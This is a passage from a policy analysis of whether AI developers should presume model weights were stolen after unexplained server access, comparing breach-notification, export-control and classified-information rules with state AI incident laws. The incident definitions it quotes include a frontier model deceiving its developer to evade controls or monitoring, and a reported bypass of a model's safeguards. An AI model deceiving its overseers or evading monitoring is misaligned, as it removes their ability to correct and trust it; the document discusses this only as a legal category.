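| Mitigation | A reliable promise that the recipient destroyed the records | A closed account and new credentials |

The developer would almost certainly have to report. It can't show a low probability of copying when an unknown person could have accessed the whole file during 17 unrecorded hours.

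Actual acquisition is the factor that applies best to weights, because it directly concerns whether someone took a copy. A laptop's own disk may show whether anyone opened its files, but the best evidence that someone copied weights across a network may be in logs on several other machines. If one set of logs is lost, investigators may be unable to tell whether anyone copied the weights, a question that a forensic examiner could have answered for a laptop. Even for laptops, HHS did not consider it reasonable to delay notice in the hope that a lost computer would be found.

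The factor concerning the nature of the information can be adapted to model weights. Re-identifying patients has no counterpart, but a regulator could ask whether the account reached enough of the weights to run the model, since a few fragments of a weight file are worth much less than the whole file. Drafters should be careful with this factor because it mixes how serious a theft would be with how likely it is that one occurred. A powerful model makes theft more serious and gives a thief more reason to try, but it doesn't make it more likely that a particular login ended in a copy.

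The recipient's identity matters too, but it will seldom help a developer that doesn't know who logged in. If the team traces the account to a contractor's forgotten test, a confidentiality agreement and an examination of the contractor's machines might be enough to rebut the presumption. HHS warned in the Federal Register that an organisation may be able to rely on assurances from an employee or another regulated body, but not from certain outsiders.

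Mitigation is the hardest factor to apply to model weights. A doctor who receives a fax by mistake can shred it and confirm this, but an intruder who has copied a model won't confirm deleting it, and rotating credentials only prevents further copying. Mitigation works better for agent permissions and training data, because a developer can revoke a token or restore a backup. HHS accepts backups as mitigation when ransomware has damaged the integrity of patient files.

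HIPAA's third exception may be more useful for weights than two of the law's factors. It applies when the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information. A developer could make a comparable argument if its server's outgoing link was too slow to send out a copy of the weights, but it would still have to rule out other routes, such as someone physically removing a drive.

### What other breach laws presume

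Two US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules come closer than HIPAA to the presumption that would be needed for AI model weights.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers health apps and similar services outside HIPAA. The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders, which since 2024 have had to report incidents involving at least 500 consumers to the FTC within 30 days. Both rules define the reportable event as unauthorised acquisition of data, and both presume acquisition from unauthorised access unless the company has "reliable evidence" that nobody acquired the data or could reasonably have done so.

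The Safeguards Rule presumes that data was acquired, which is much clearer than HIPAA's presumption that it was "compromised". In the 48-hour case, it would presume that the account's user copied the weights. Reliable evidence that the link was too slow to copy them could rebut this. The rule also treats encrypted data as unencrypted if an intruder reached the key. A rule for weights should copy that clause, since encryption doesn't protect a file from someone who also has the key.

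The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-P, as amended in 2024, applies to brokers, investment companies and advisers. If a firm knows that an intruder got into a system but can't tell whose sensitive data the intruder reached, it must notify everyone whose sensitive data was on that system. It can leave out a customer only if it reasonably determines that the intruder did not reach that customer's data. An equivalent rule for a server holding four models would treat all four as exposed after an intrusion until the developer could exclude some of them. *Mt. Clemens Pottery* similarly shifted the burden of proof to employers with poor records.

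Regulation S-P, however, keeps a version of the test that HHS abandoned. A firm need not notify customers if it conducts a reasonable investigation and concludes that misuse causing "substantial harm or inconvenience" is not reasonably likely.

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify its national regulator of a personal data breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Under the GDPR's recitals, the organisation has to demonstrate that risk is unlikely. But European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware only once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The presumption of risk therefore applies only after the organisation has determined whether a compromise occurred, which is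 the question that matters most for model weights.

| Rule | What comes first | What the organisation must assume | How it avoids notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Impermissible access, acquisition, use or disclosure | A breach | Low probability of compromise |
| FTC's two rules | Unauthorised access | Acquisition | Reliable evidence against acquisition |
| Regulation S-P | An intruder in a system, with unclear reach | That the intruder reached everyone's data there | Excluding particular customers, or finding substantial harm unlikely |
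| GDPR Article 33 | A personal data breach | Some risk to people | Showing that risk is unlikely |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed raising Article 33's threshold as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package. Organisations would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to result in a *high* risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree before the change can take effect.

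Besides removing minor reports, the Commission's proposal would change what happens when an organisation cannot tell how risky a breach is. At present, the organisation must notify. Under the proposal, it would not have to unless it had grounds to think that a high risk was likely. This may be sensible for the thousands of small mistakes that European regulators hear about each year. For model weights, it would again let companies benefit from keeping poor records.

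### M.D. Anderson and the missing outsider

All of these presumptions lead to a notice. In 2021, a federal appeals court considered whether HHS could punish the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas on similarly incomplete evidence.

In 2012 and 2013, M.D. Anderson lost control of three unencrypted devices that together held information on more than 33,000 patients. A thief took a laptop from an employee's home, and two other people each lost a USB drive. The centre reported the incidents to HHS, which fined it $4,348,000 for failing to encrypt the devices and for disclosing the patients' information. According to Midpage's *M.D. Anderson v. HHS*, an administrative judge and an appeals board upheld the fine even though there was no evidence that the data had reached anyone outside the centre.

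The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the fine. HIPAA's privacy rule defines disclosure as releasing, transferring, giving access to or divulging information outside the organisation that holds it. According to a summary on the legal website JD Supra, the court held that this requires an affirmative act, and that HHS had to prove that someone outside had actually received the information. Having a device stolen is not an affirmative act, and losing a USB drive does not prove that anyone received the information on it.

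That was one of four grounds for vacating the penalty. The court also held that the centre had met the encryption requirement by adopting encryption tools, even though it had not used them on these devices. Hunton's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates MD Anderson HIPAA Penalty* quotes the court's explanation that the regulation "does not require a covered entity to warrant" that its encryption gives perfect protection. The other two grounds were that HHS had treated similar organisations more leniently and had misread the limits on fines. HHS had conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000. Proof that a stranger had read the files would therefore not have been enough to uphold the full penalty.

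Even so, the decision distinguishes presuming a breach to require notice from presuming one to justify a fine. The same stolen laptop could oblige the centre to notify its patients without justifying a fine for disclosure, because uncertainty about where the data went counted against the centre on notice but against HHS on the fine.

In 2013, HHS reasoned in the Federal Register that every breach must involve an impermissible use or disclosure, so it could fine an organisation for that violation even if the organisation had sent all the required notices. After *M.D. Anderson*, HHS can no longer safely rely on that reasoning, at least in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where the decision binds lower courts. An organisation may presume a breach because it cannot rule one out, which does not prove that it disclosed anything.

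The decision also fits awkwardly with the ransomware guidance, in which HHS calls an attacker's encryption of files a "disclosure", even though a hospital does not act affirmatively when criminals lock its computers. The duty to notify probably survives, because the definition of a breach also covers acquisition and access. But HHS treats both terms as forms of use or disclosure, so a hospital could argue otherwise. The court was considering a fine and did not decide the question.

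For weights, it is safer to presume copying when requiring a confidential report, but to require proof of copying before imposing a fine for the loss itself. A regulator could still penalise failures it can prove directly, such as not reporting the login or not keeping legally required logs. In the 48-hour case, it could prove that the disk was full without knowing where the model is.

### What the breach counts can tell

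HHS has published breach figures for well over a decade, but they provide little evidence about the presumption's effect. Before the 2013 change, lawyers writing on JD Supra predicted more notifications. HHS expected about 19,000 reports a year, based on what it had received in 2010 and 2011, with about 250 of them concerning breaches that affected 500 or more people.

HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* gives 74,299 small breaches for 2024, almost four times the expected number, and 663 large ones, more than two and a half times the expected number.

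| | Large breaches (500 or more people) | Small breaches |
|---|---|---|
| HHS's annual forecast in 2013 | 250 | 18,750 |
| 2020 | 656 | 66,509 |
| 2022 | 626 | 63,966 |
| 2024 | 663 | 74,299 |

The timing suggests that the presumption caused little of the rise in large breaches. HHS opens a review of every large breach that an organisation reports, and it opened 257 in 2013, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. That is close to the earlier level, although organisations had to comply with the new test only from late September that year. The number of large breaches rose by 61% in 2020, seven years after the rule changed. Hacking accounted for 81% of large breaches in 2024, and HHS had always thought that hacking into an unencrypted database would count as a breach under both the old test and the new one.

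If the presumption had any effect, it should be easier to find among small incidents, such as a misdirected letter that an organisation could once have decided posed no significant risk of harm. Unauthorised access or disclosure, the category that includes such letters, made up 84% of small breaches in 2011 and 74% in 2012, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014). In 2024 it made up 94%. The presumption may have led organisations to report more minor mistakes, but the higher share could also reflect fewer lost and stolen laptops or better staff training in what to report.

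There seems to be no estimate of the rule change's causal effect. The rule changed across the whole country at once, so no hospitals remained under the old test for comparison. Over the same years, providers moved their records onto computers, and ransomware became a major criminal business. The most useful figure would be the number of assessments that ended in a decision not to notify, but organisations keep those assessments in their own files.

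HHS rarely investigates small breaches. In August 2016 it announced, in a notice that the law firm Mintz reproduces, that its regional offices would more widely investigate the causes of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people. In 2024 it opened two such investigations, or about one for every 37,000 small breaches that organisations reported. An organisation that wrongly decides not to report is even harder to catch, because there is no report to prompt an investigation and a patient or employee usually has to complain.

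After a patient complained, HHS found that Sentara Hospitals, a Virginia group, had sent 577 patients' information to the wrong addresses but reported a breach affecting only eight. Sentara maintained that a letter without a diagnosis or other medical details did not count as a breach, even after HHS told it otherwise, and in 2019 it paid $2.175 million to settle. The case shows that HHS will pursue an organisation that refuses to report. But it is a weak test of the presumption, because Sentara was mistaken about the law and nobody doubted where the letters had gone. Cases in which HHS punished an organisation for misjudging an uncertain risk are hard to find.

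Investigations of large breaches are much more common, but they mostly concern the security failures behind a breach. HHS closed 152 breach reviews in 2013, requiring corrective action in 121 and finding no violation in 21. A hospital can suffer a real theft without breaking any rule, so those 21 cases don't measure false alarms. In 2024, HHS completed 785 breach investigations, 12 of which ended in settlements or fines totalling about $7.8 million.

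Complaints of over-notification predate the presumption. In 2013, HHS said it had received reports of incidents that plainly were not breaches, including some in which nobody had broken the privacy rule. It expected such reports to become rarer as organisations gained experience. The average small breach in 2024 affected fewer than five people, and 60% of the reports concerned paper records. Many of the letters notifying patients were probably about something trivial, but HHS's figures don't measure whether patients stopped reading them.

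If developers over-reported possible compromises of weights, the reports would go to a small government office instead of millions of patients, so public fatigue would matter less than whether the office has enough skilled staff to examine them. Investigations would also be more expensive. HHS put the average cost of investigating a small breach at $281, which is plausible for a misdirected fax. Searching a computing cluster for signs of a foreign intelligence service would cost far more, which is a reason to choose a narrower trigger than HIPAA's.

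Any such trigger also depends on someone noticing it. In its 2024 investigations, HHS found organisations that never reviewed their system records, or did so only after an incident. HIPAA requires regular review and treats a breach as discovered once reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Without similar duties, a presumption for model weights would apply mainly to developers that monitor their servers closely enough to spot an unknown account.

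## How export control treats possible access

A hospital must presume a breach when someone opens a patient's file without permission. Under US export control, by contrast, a person who could have read a controlled file counts as having received it only once they see its contents. Yet in January 2025 the agency that runs those controls wrote a strict presumption for advanced computer chips, because it no longer trusted what chip buyers told the factories.

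### Exports that never leave the country

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2016) defines an export as shipping, sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. Its regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user. Emailing a controlled chip design to Germany is an export. Showing the design to a German engineer in Texas on a work visa is a "deemed export", which means releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. BIS treats this as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

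The "presumption of denial" that export lawyers often mention is a policy for deciding licence applications, under which BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives it a good reason not to. The official may know exactly what the applicant wants to ship, and to whom. A presumption of compromise differs because it is a presumption about facts, for cases in which nobody knows what happened.

BIS has also had a factual presumption that had almost no effect, since a presumption only matters when someone has to decide without knowing the facts. Its rules exempt "fundamental research", which researchers intend to publish, and they used to state that university research was presumed to qualify. In 2016 eleven commenters asked BIS to keep that statement, but it declined because the exemption depends only on whether the research meets the definition.

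### Why potential access is not a release

A deemed export requires a "release", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines as either an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person. In the 2016 rulemaking, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because such access by definition reveals nothing. Three commenters worried that the wording did not make this clear enough, but BIS thought the wording was clear and left it unchanged.

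BIS also considered database break-ins. A person who uses a password or a hack to take technology causes the release, and needs the same authorisation as an exporter. The "unwitting victim" is not responsible for the theft. A victim can still be liable if it conspired with the thief, or stored the technology in the database knowing that the thief would later take it illegally.

In the 48-hour case, the developer has probably not exported anything. The unknown account could read the weights, but nobody can show that its user did. Even if the user copied the whole file, the user rather than the developer would have broken the law, and only if they were a foreign person or sent the file abroad. A presumption that someone copied the weights would not establish the user's nationality or location.

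This is a sensible way to assign blame, because a company that is burgled shouldn't automatically face the penalties for smuggling. But it is a poor way to decide whether to warn anyone, since a government worried about a stolen model needs to hear about potential access before actual access is established. BIS was writing rules about who needs a licence, so it had little reason to deal with warnings.

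The rules treat encrypted technology similarly. Sending unclassified technology abroad isn't an export if the sender encrypts it before it crosses a border, keeps it encrypted until it reaches the recipient's own secure network, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intend to store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. The encryption has to meet a US government standard or work at least as well. Some commenters wanted any "commercially reasonable" method to count, but BIS refused. Being able to access a file encrypted this way is not a release either.

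The key is the weak point in the export exemption for encrypted data. BIS first proposed to treat keys and passwords as controlled exports themselves, but companies pointed out that they store and send keys separately from the data. The final rule requires authorisation for handing over a key only if the person has "knowledge" that doing so will result in an unauthorised release. An encrypted copy of the weights on a foreign server could therefore fall outside the export rules, but this exemption, like HIPAA's for encrypted data, would not help with the server in the 48-hour case.

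### Knowledge and red flags

Export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts, or from a deliberate effort to avoid learning the facts. An exporter who suspects that a customer is a front for a foreign army can't avoid liability by not asking about it.

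BIS supplements this definition with a list of "red flags", or warning signs about a sale. A buyer might offer to overpay, for example, or name a freight company as the final destination. An exporter that sees a red flag has to investigate. If it can't resolve the doubt, BIS advises it to request an advisory opinion or apply for a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Without a red flag, an exporter can generally accept what the customer says.

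An unexplained login would be a reasonable red flag. It would oblige the developer to investigate even if no one had yet concluded that the weights had been taken. The definition of knowledge is meant to cover deliberate avoidance of facts, so it would cover a developer that switched off its logs to avoid bad news. Like the US court rule on lost electronic records, it would penalise that developer far more readily than one that lost logs through carelessness, for example because a disk filled up.

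Red flags also suit exporters better than victims of intrusions, because an exporter with doubts can hold the shipment until it has an answer. By the time a developer notices an unknown account, any copy of the weights may have been abroad for days, and waiting for an answer no longer protects anyone. A red flag for weights would therefore need a deadline and a default assumption about what happened, to be applied if the developer can't find out in time.

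### From a warning sign to a presumption

BIS made a similar change for chips after a red flag proved too weak. Many companies that design advanced chips send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. A packager then mounts the bare piece of silicon, called a die, in a finished product. The packager may be a different company, so the foundry does not always know what the finished chip can do.

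Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance thresholds. The most powerful are classified as 3A090.a. A designer who wanted such a chip for a forbidden customer could understate its speed to the foundry.

In October 2023, BIS introduced Red Flag 19, which warned foundries about products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory used in AI chips. It applied whatever the customer claimed. But BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the export control thresholds. A customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some contracts barred foundries from examining the design file, and a foundry that did might still be unable to tell how fast the chip would be.

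The foundry rule of January 2025 replaced this guesswork with a presumption. It applies when a foundry or packager wants to export, re-export or transfer a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern processors. The chip is presumed to fall under 3A090.a and to have been designed or marketed for data centres. Unless the company overcomes the presumption, it must follow all the rules for such chips, which at that time included a worldwide licence requirement.

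There are three ways to overcome it:

1. The chip's designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or qualifies as an "authorised" designer.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product is below a transistor limit.
3. A packager on a second approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block, and the list of approved packagers had 24. To choose them, officials considered each company's compliance record, ownership, location and ability to prevent diversion. BIS can suspend or remove a company, and listed companies must report material changes.

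Authorised designers were a larger group. Until 13 April 2026, the category covered any designer headquartered in Taiwan or one of a set of friendly countries, if it had no location or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country and agreed to supply information to its foundry. The foundry had to send this information to BIS every quarter, along with the designer's name and contact details, the products and quantities sold, and a completed vetting form. An unresolved "yes" on the form counts as another red flag. After that date, a designer can be authorised only if it has applied for the approved list, and only for 180 days.

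### Letting approved third parties rebut

The foundry presumption is much less open-ended than the ones courts use. Nobody weighs whether the evidence is evenly balanced, so the choice between Thayer's and Morgan's views hardly arises. An attestation from the right company is enough to overcome the presumption, but a customer's own assurance is not. Missing evidence counts against the exporter, because the presumption stands if neither the foundry nor an approved packager can confirm the transistor count and no approved or authorised designer is involved.

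The presumption is also often wrong, because ordinary phone processors use the same manufacturing processes as data-centre chips. BIS acknowledged that the broader requirement could catch a substantial number of low-risk transactions, and relied on the approved lists to let most of them through. Even a presumption that is often wrong, as one for model weights might be, can be tolerable if innocent companies can overcome it quickly.

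BIS made the presumption easier to rebut by choosing facts that someone in the supply chain could check. The foundry knows which process it used. Under the BIS rule, it calculates the transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as having 25 billion, even if its designer left part of it empty. The figure may be too high, but a dishonest customer cannot lower it by understating the number of transistors.

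A hardware cap on a server's outgoing link would work in much the same way for weights, because it limits how much data can leave no matter what an intruder tries.

| Part of the rule | Advanced chips | A possible version for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A logic chip made with an advanced process | An unexplained account that could read the weights |
| Presumed fact | It is a controlled data-centre chip | Someone copied the weights |
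| Burden | On the foundry or packager | On the developer |
| Rebuttal evidence | An approved or authorised designer, or an attested transistor count | An approved cloud provider's attestation of how much data left |
| Consequence | A licence requirement | A confidential report |

If approved third parties could rebut a presumption of compromise, the developer would no longer be vouching for itself, but that alone would not make up for missing logs. A chip packager has the chip in hand when it attests. But a forensic firm that arrives a week after the login has only the surviving records, so it can't attest to 17 hours that nobody recorded. A third party would be much more useful if it had been measuring the server's traffic all along.

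BIS's version isn't wholly independent either, because the second route lets a foundry attest to its own packaging. The original list of approved packagers also included TSMC and Samsung, which run foundries themselves. BIS seems to have decided that a vetted company with a lot to lose would tell the truth. That is probably reasonable for a few large manufacturers, but a regulator should be slower to assume it about a cloud provider whose largest customer is the developer under suspicion.

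BIS presented the rule partly as an answer to companies' requests for clearer instructions on how to check their customers. The burden falls mostly on designers outside the approved group. A start-up with a harmless but large chip may need a licence that an established rival does not, and the location of a company's headquarters is a poor indicator of its honesty. BIS estimated that the rule would add 375 licence applications a year. It also stated that a failed application to join an approved list would not count against a company seeking a licence, so that companies would not be deterred from applying.

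Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has since narrowed the options for overcoming the presumption when a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. The change took effect on 19 November 2026 and makes foundries more dependent on the lists of approved and authorised designers. Drafters who adopted a similar presumption for model weights should expect pressure to tighten it too, because each evasion gives the regulator a reason to accept fewer kinds of proof.

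### The short life of the control on weights

BIS issued a broader rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, in the same week as the foundry rule. It created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Weights already published by their developer were exempt.

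The government never enforced the diffusion rule. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The formal repeal took much longer, and Gayed (2026) reported it in December 2026 in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The repeal appears to leave the United States without a standing export control written specifically for model weights.

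Even if 4E091 had been in force, it would have done little about the 48-hour login. It controlled what a developer sent or showed to foreigners, and under the 2016 definitions, the thief would still have been responsible for a theft. The control might have given developers a reason to guard their weights more closely, but it did not treat an unexplained login as a sign of an export.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

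In June 2026, Commerce again moved to control exports of AI models, this time without a published rule. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against misuse in hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting the Mythos or Fable models to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It expressly covered deemed exports, so the requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

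This was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not mention. Commerce had often used such letters for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique it had seen found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

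The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the letter did not restrict.

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do this, because customers only use these models remotely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

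It was also unclear what evidence would have satisfied the government. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick which evidentiary thresholds he had applied and what Anthropic would have to show before he lifted the requirement. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified at a July hearing that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

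Commerce first eased the controls on 26 June, when it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to DW, Anthropic had committed to him that it would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

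None of those commitments required Anthropic to sort its users by nationality, which it would have needed to do to obey the letter without shutting down. The requirement was selective on paper, but the company could not practically apply it selectively, so it worked as a total ban. The foundry rule, by contrast, named its approved companies on the day BIS published it and gave exporters until 31 January 2025, about two weeks, to comply. Anthropic got its list of approved organisations two weeks after switching the models off.

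A total shutdown may have been justified if foreign spies really were about to exploit the models. In that case, the government should openly order a total shutdown and justify it as one, rather than cause one because a company lacks a database of its customers' passports. Longer notice would also have let Anthropic try to build the checks.

A presumption of compromise could go wrong in the same way as the letter, although the letter did not concern stolen weights and contained no presumption in the legal sense. Suppose that after the 48-hour login a regulator ordered the developer to suspend every customer it could not prove was unconnected to the intruder. The developer doesn't know who the intruder is, so it couldn't clear anyone and would have to suspend every customer. It could comply that evening with an order limited to accounts that had reached the weights server.

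In November, BIS took a more targeted approach to remote use, though for chips rather than models. The rule that narrowed the foundry presumption also requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other embargoed places. A data centre can usually find out where a large corporate customer is based, which is far easier than checking the nationality of every chatbot user.

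### Classified documents that nobody can find

The US rules for companies that hold classified information come much closer to presuming a loss. The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual binds contractors that do classified government work. Under its 2006 edition, they had to presume that classified material was lost if they could not locate it within a reasonable time, until their investigation determined otherwise.

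That sentence is no longer in the reporting rule. The manual became a federal regulation in 2020. In the July 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* mentions a "presumed loss" only as one of the things a contractor must look into, and has no rule for when to presume one. Anyone who cites the current regulation as a model for a presumption of compromise is therefore relying on wording it no longer contains.

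The remaining rules still require a contractor to start a preliminary inquiry immediately after receiving a report of a security violation that involves classified information. If the inquiry confirms a loss, a compromise or even a suspected compromise, the contractor must promptly report it to the government agency that supervises its security. When the investigation ends, the contractor must submit a final report with specific reasons for concluding that a compromise did or did not happen. By comparison, a hospital that decides against notifying patients can keep its reasoning in its own files.

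The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) also differs from export law in defining "access" as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". Under that definition, the unknown account in the 48-hour case had access to the weights whether or not its user opened the file. BIS would call the same situation potential access and find no release. The NISPOM definition is used to set out what a contractor must protect and report, while the export rule is used to determine who needed a licence.

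A duty to report suspected compromise would cover the 48-hour login without any presumption, as would a duty triggered by access. A presumption would matter later, when the investigation had ended and the 17 hours were still unaccounted for. The old wording covered that stage by treating the material as lost until someone showed that it wasn't.

The old trigger, "cannot be located," would work for a backup drive missing from the inventory, but it would need changing for weights copied over a network, because copying leaves the original file in place. The nearest equivalent for a network copy is a period of access that the developer can't account for.

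After a reportable cyber incident, a defence contractor with a security clearance must also give Defense Department staff, on request, access to the equipment and information they need for forensic analysis, so that they can determine whether anyone took department data, and which data. Commercial AI developers generally do not have that duty, because their weights are not classified. Without a similar duty, a regulator that presumed a compromise would still have to rely on the developer's account of what its machines contained.

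## What AI incident laws require today

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, but none of these laws would require a developer to report the 48-hour login. Even a developer with proof that someone had stolen its best model would not have to report the theft to these states until it had caused serious harm.

### Three state laws and one definition

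California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The three laws cover the same companies. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but New York and Illinois can fine only large ones for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

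The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, "that results in death or bodily injury"
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or carrying out a cyberattack that does over $1 billion of damage
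3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. So does the engrossed bill (the text as one chamber passed it) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

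The injury requirement in the first item excludes both the 48-hour login and a foreign intelligence service's confirmed theft that has not yet injured anyone. The service might study the model for months before using it, and investigators might then struggle to connect an injury to the stolen copy. The second item could apply if criminals used stolen weights for a cyberattack that cost $2 billion, but only after the loss had occurred.

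The fourth item requires no injury, so legislators evidently accepted that some incidents are dangerous enough to report before they do any damage. It is hard to see why the law should require a report when a model deceives its developer but not when a hostile army has the model.

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so even a dangerous theft would have to injure someone before the 24-hour deadline applied.

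The laws also require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. If the developer in the 48-hour case had promised complete network logs for its weights servers, a state could penalise it for breaking that promise without proving a theft. But developers choose what to promise. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

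Illinois will require annual independent audits, but the audits and the framework duty don't begin until January 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. Nee's article gives January 2027, when the act as a whole takes effect, for the duty to protect weights. In the engrossed bill, the audits cover the section on frameworks and transparency reports, which is separate from the section containing the duty to report incidents.

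Developers also must not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer missing 17 hours of logs might therefore break the law by announcing that nobody copied its weights, although it could lawfully have said nothing.

### How New York narrowed its law

New York legislators started with a much broader definition. In a 2025 draft of the RAISE Act (S. 6953-A), reportable incidents included the theft or accidental release of model weights and unauthorised access to them. The incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no such harm had yet occurred. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

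Under that draft, the developer in the 48-hour case could not dispute the unauthorised access, so the argument would be about risk. The developer would point out that it had found no sign of copying, and the regulator would answer that an unknown person had spent two days within reach of a very capable model, which increased the risk whether or not anyone could prove copying. The regulator would probably have the better argument if the model could help someone build a weapon, but it might well lose if the model were weaker.

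Governor Kathy Hochul signed a later version of the bill in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, which aligned the act with California's and added the injury requirement. The maximum fines are a tenth of those in the 2025 draft.

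Hochul's concern about specificity was reasonable, since two careful lawyers could disagree about what counts as demonstrable evidence of a risk. The legislature could have addressed it by making unauthorised access to weights reportable in itself, as the federal FRONTIER Act would, but it chose a definition that is clearer mainly because it excludes almost every theft.

### How a reasonable belief differs from a presumption

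California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or when they learn "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. Illinois also gives them 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief trigger.

A reasonable-belief trigger stops a developer from delaying a report by putting off its formal conclusion that an incident occurred. California's law might allow that delay, because it doesn't define "discovering". But a reasonable belief must rest on facts the developer has learned, and a gap in the records provides very few.

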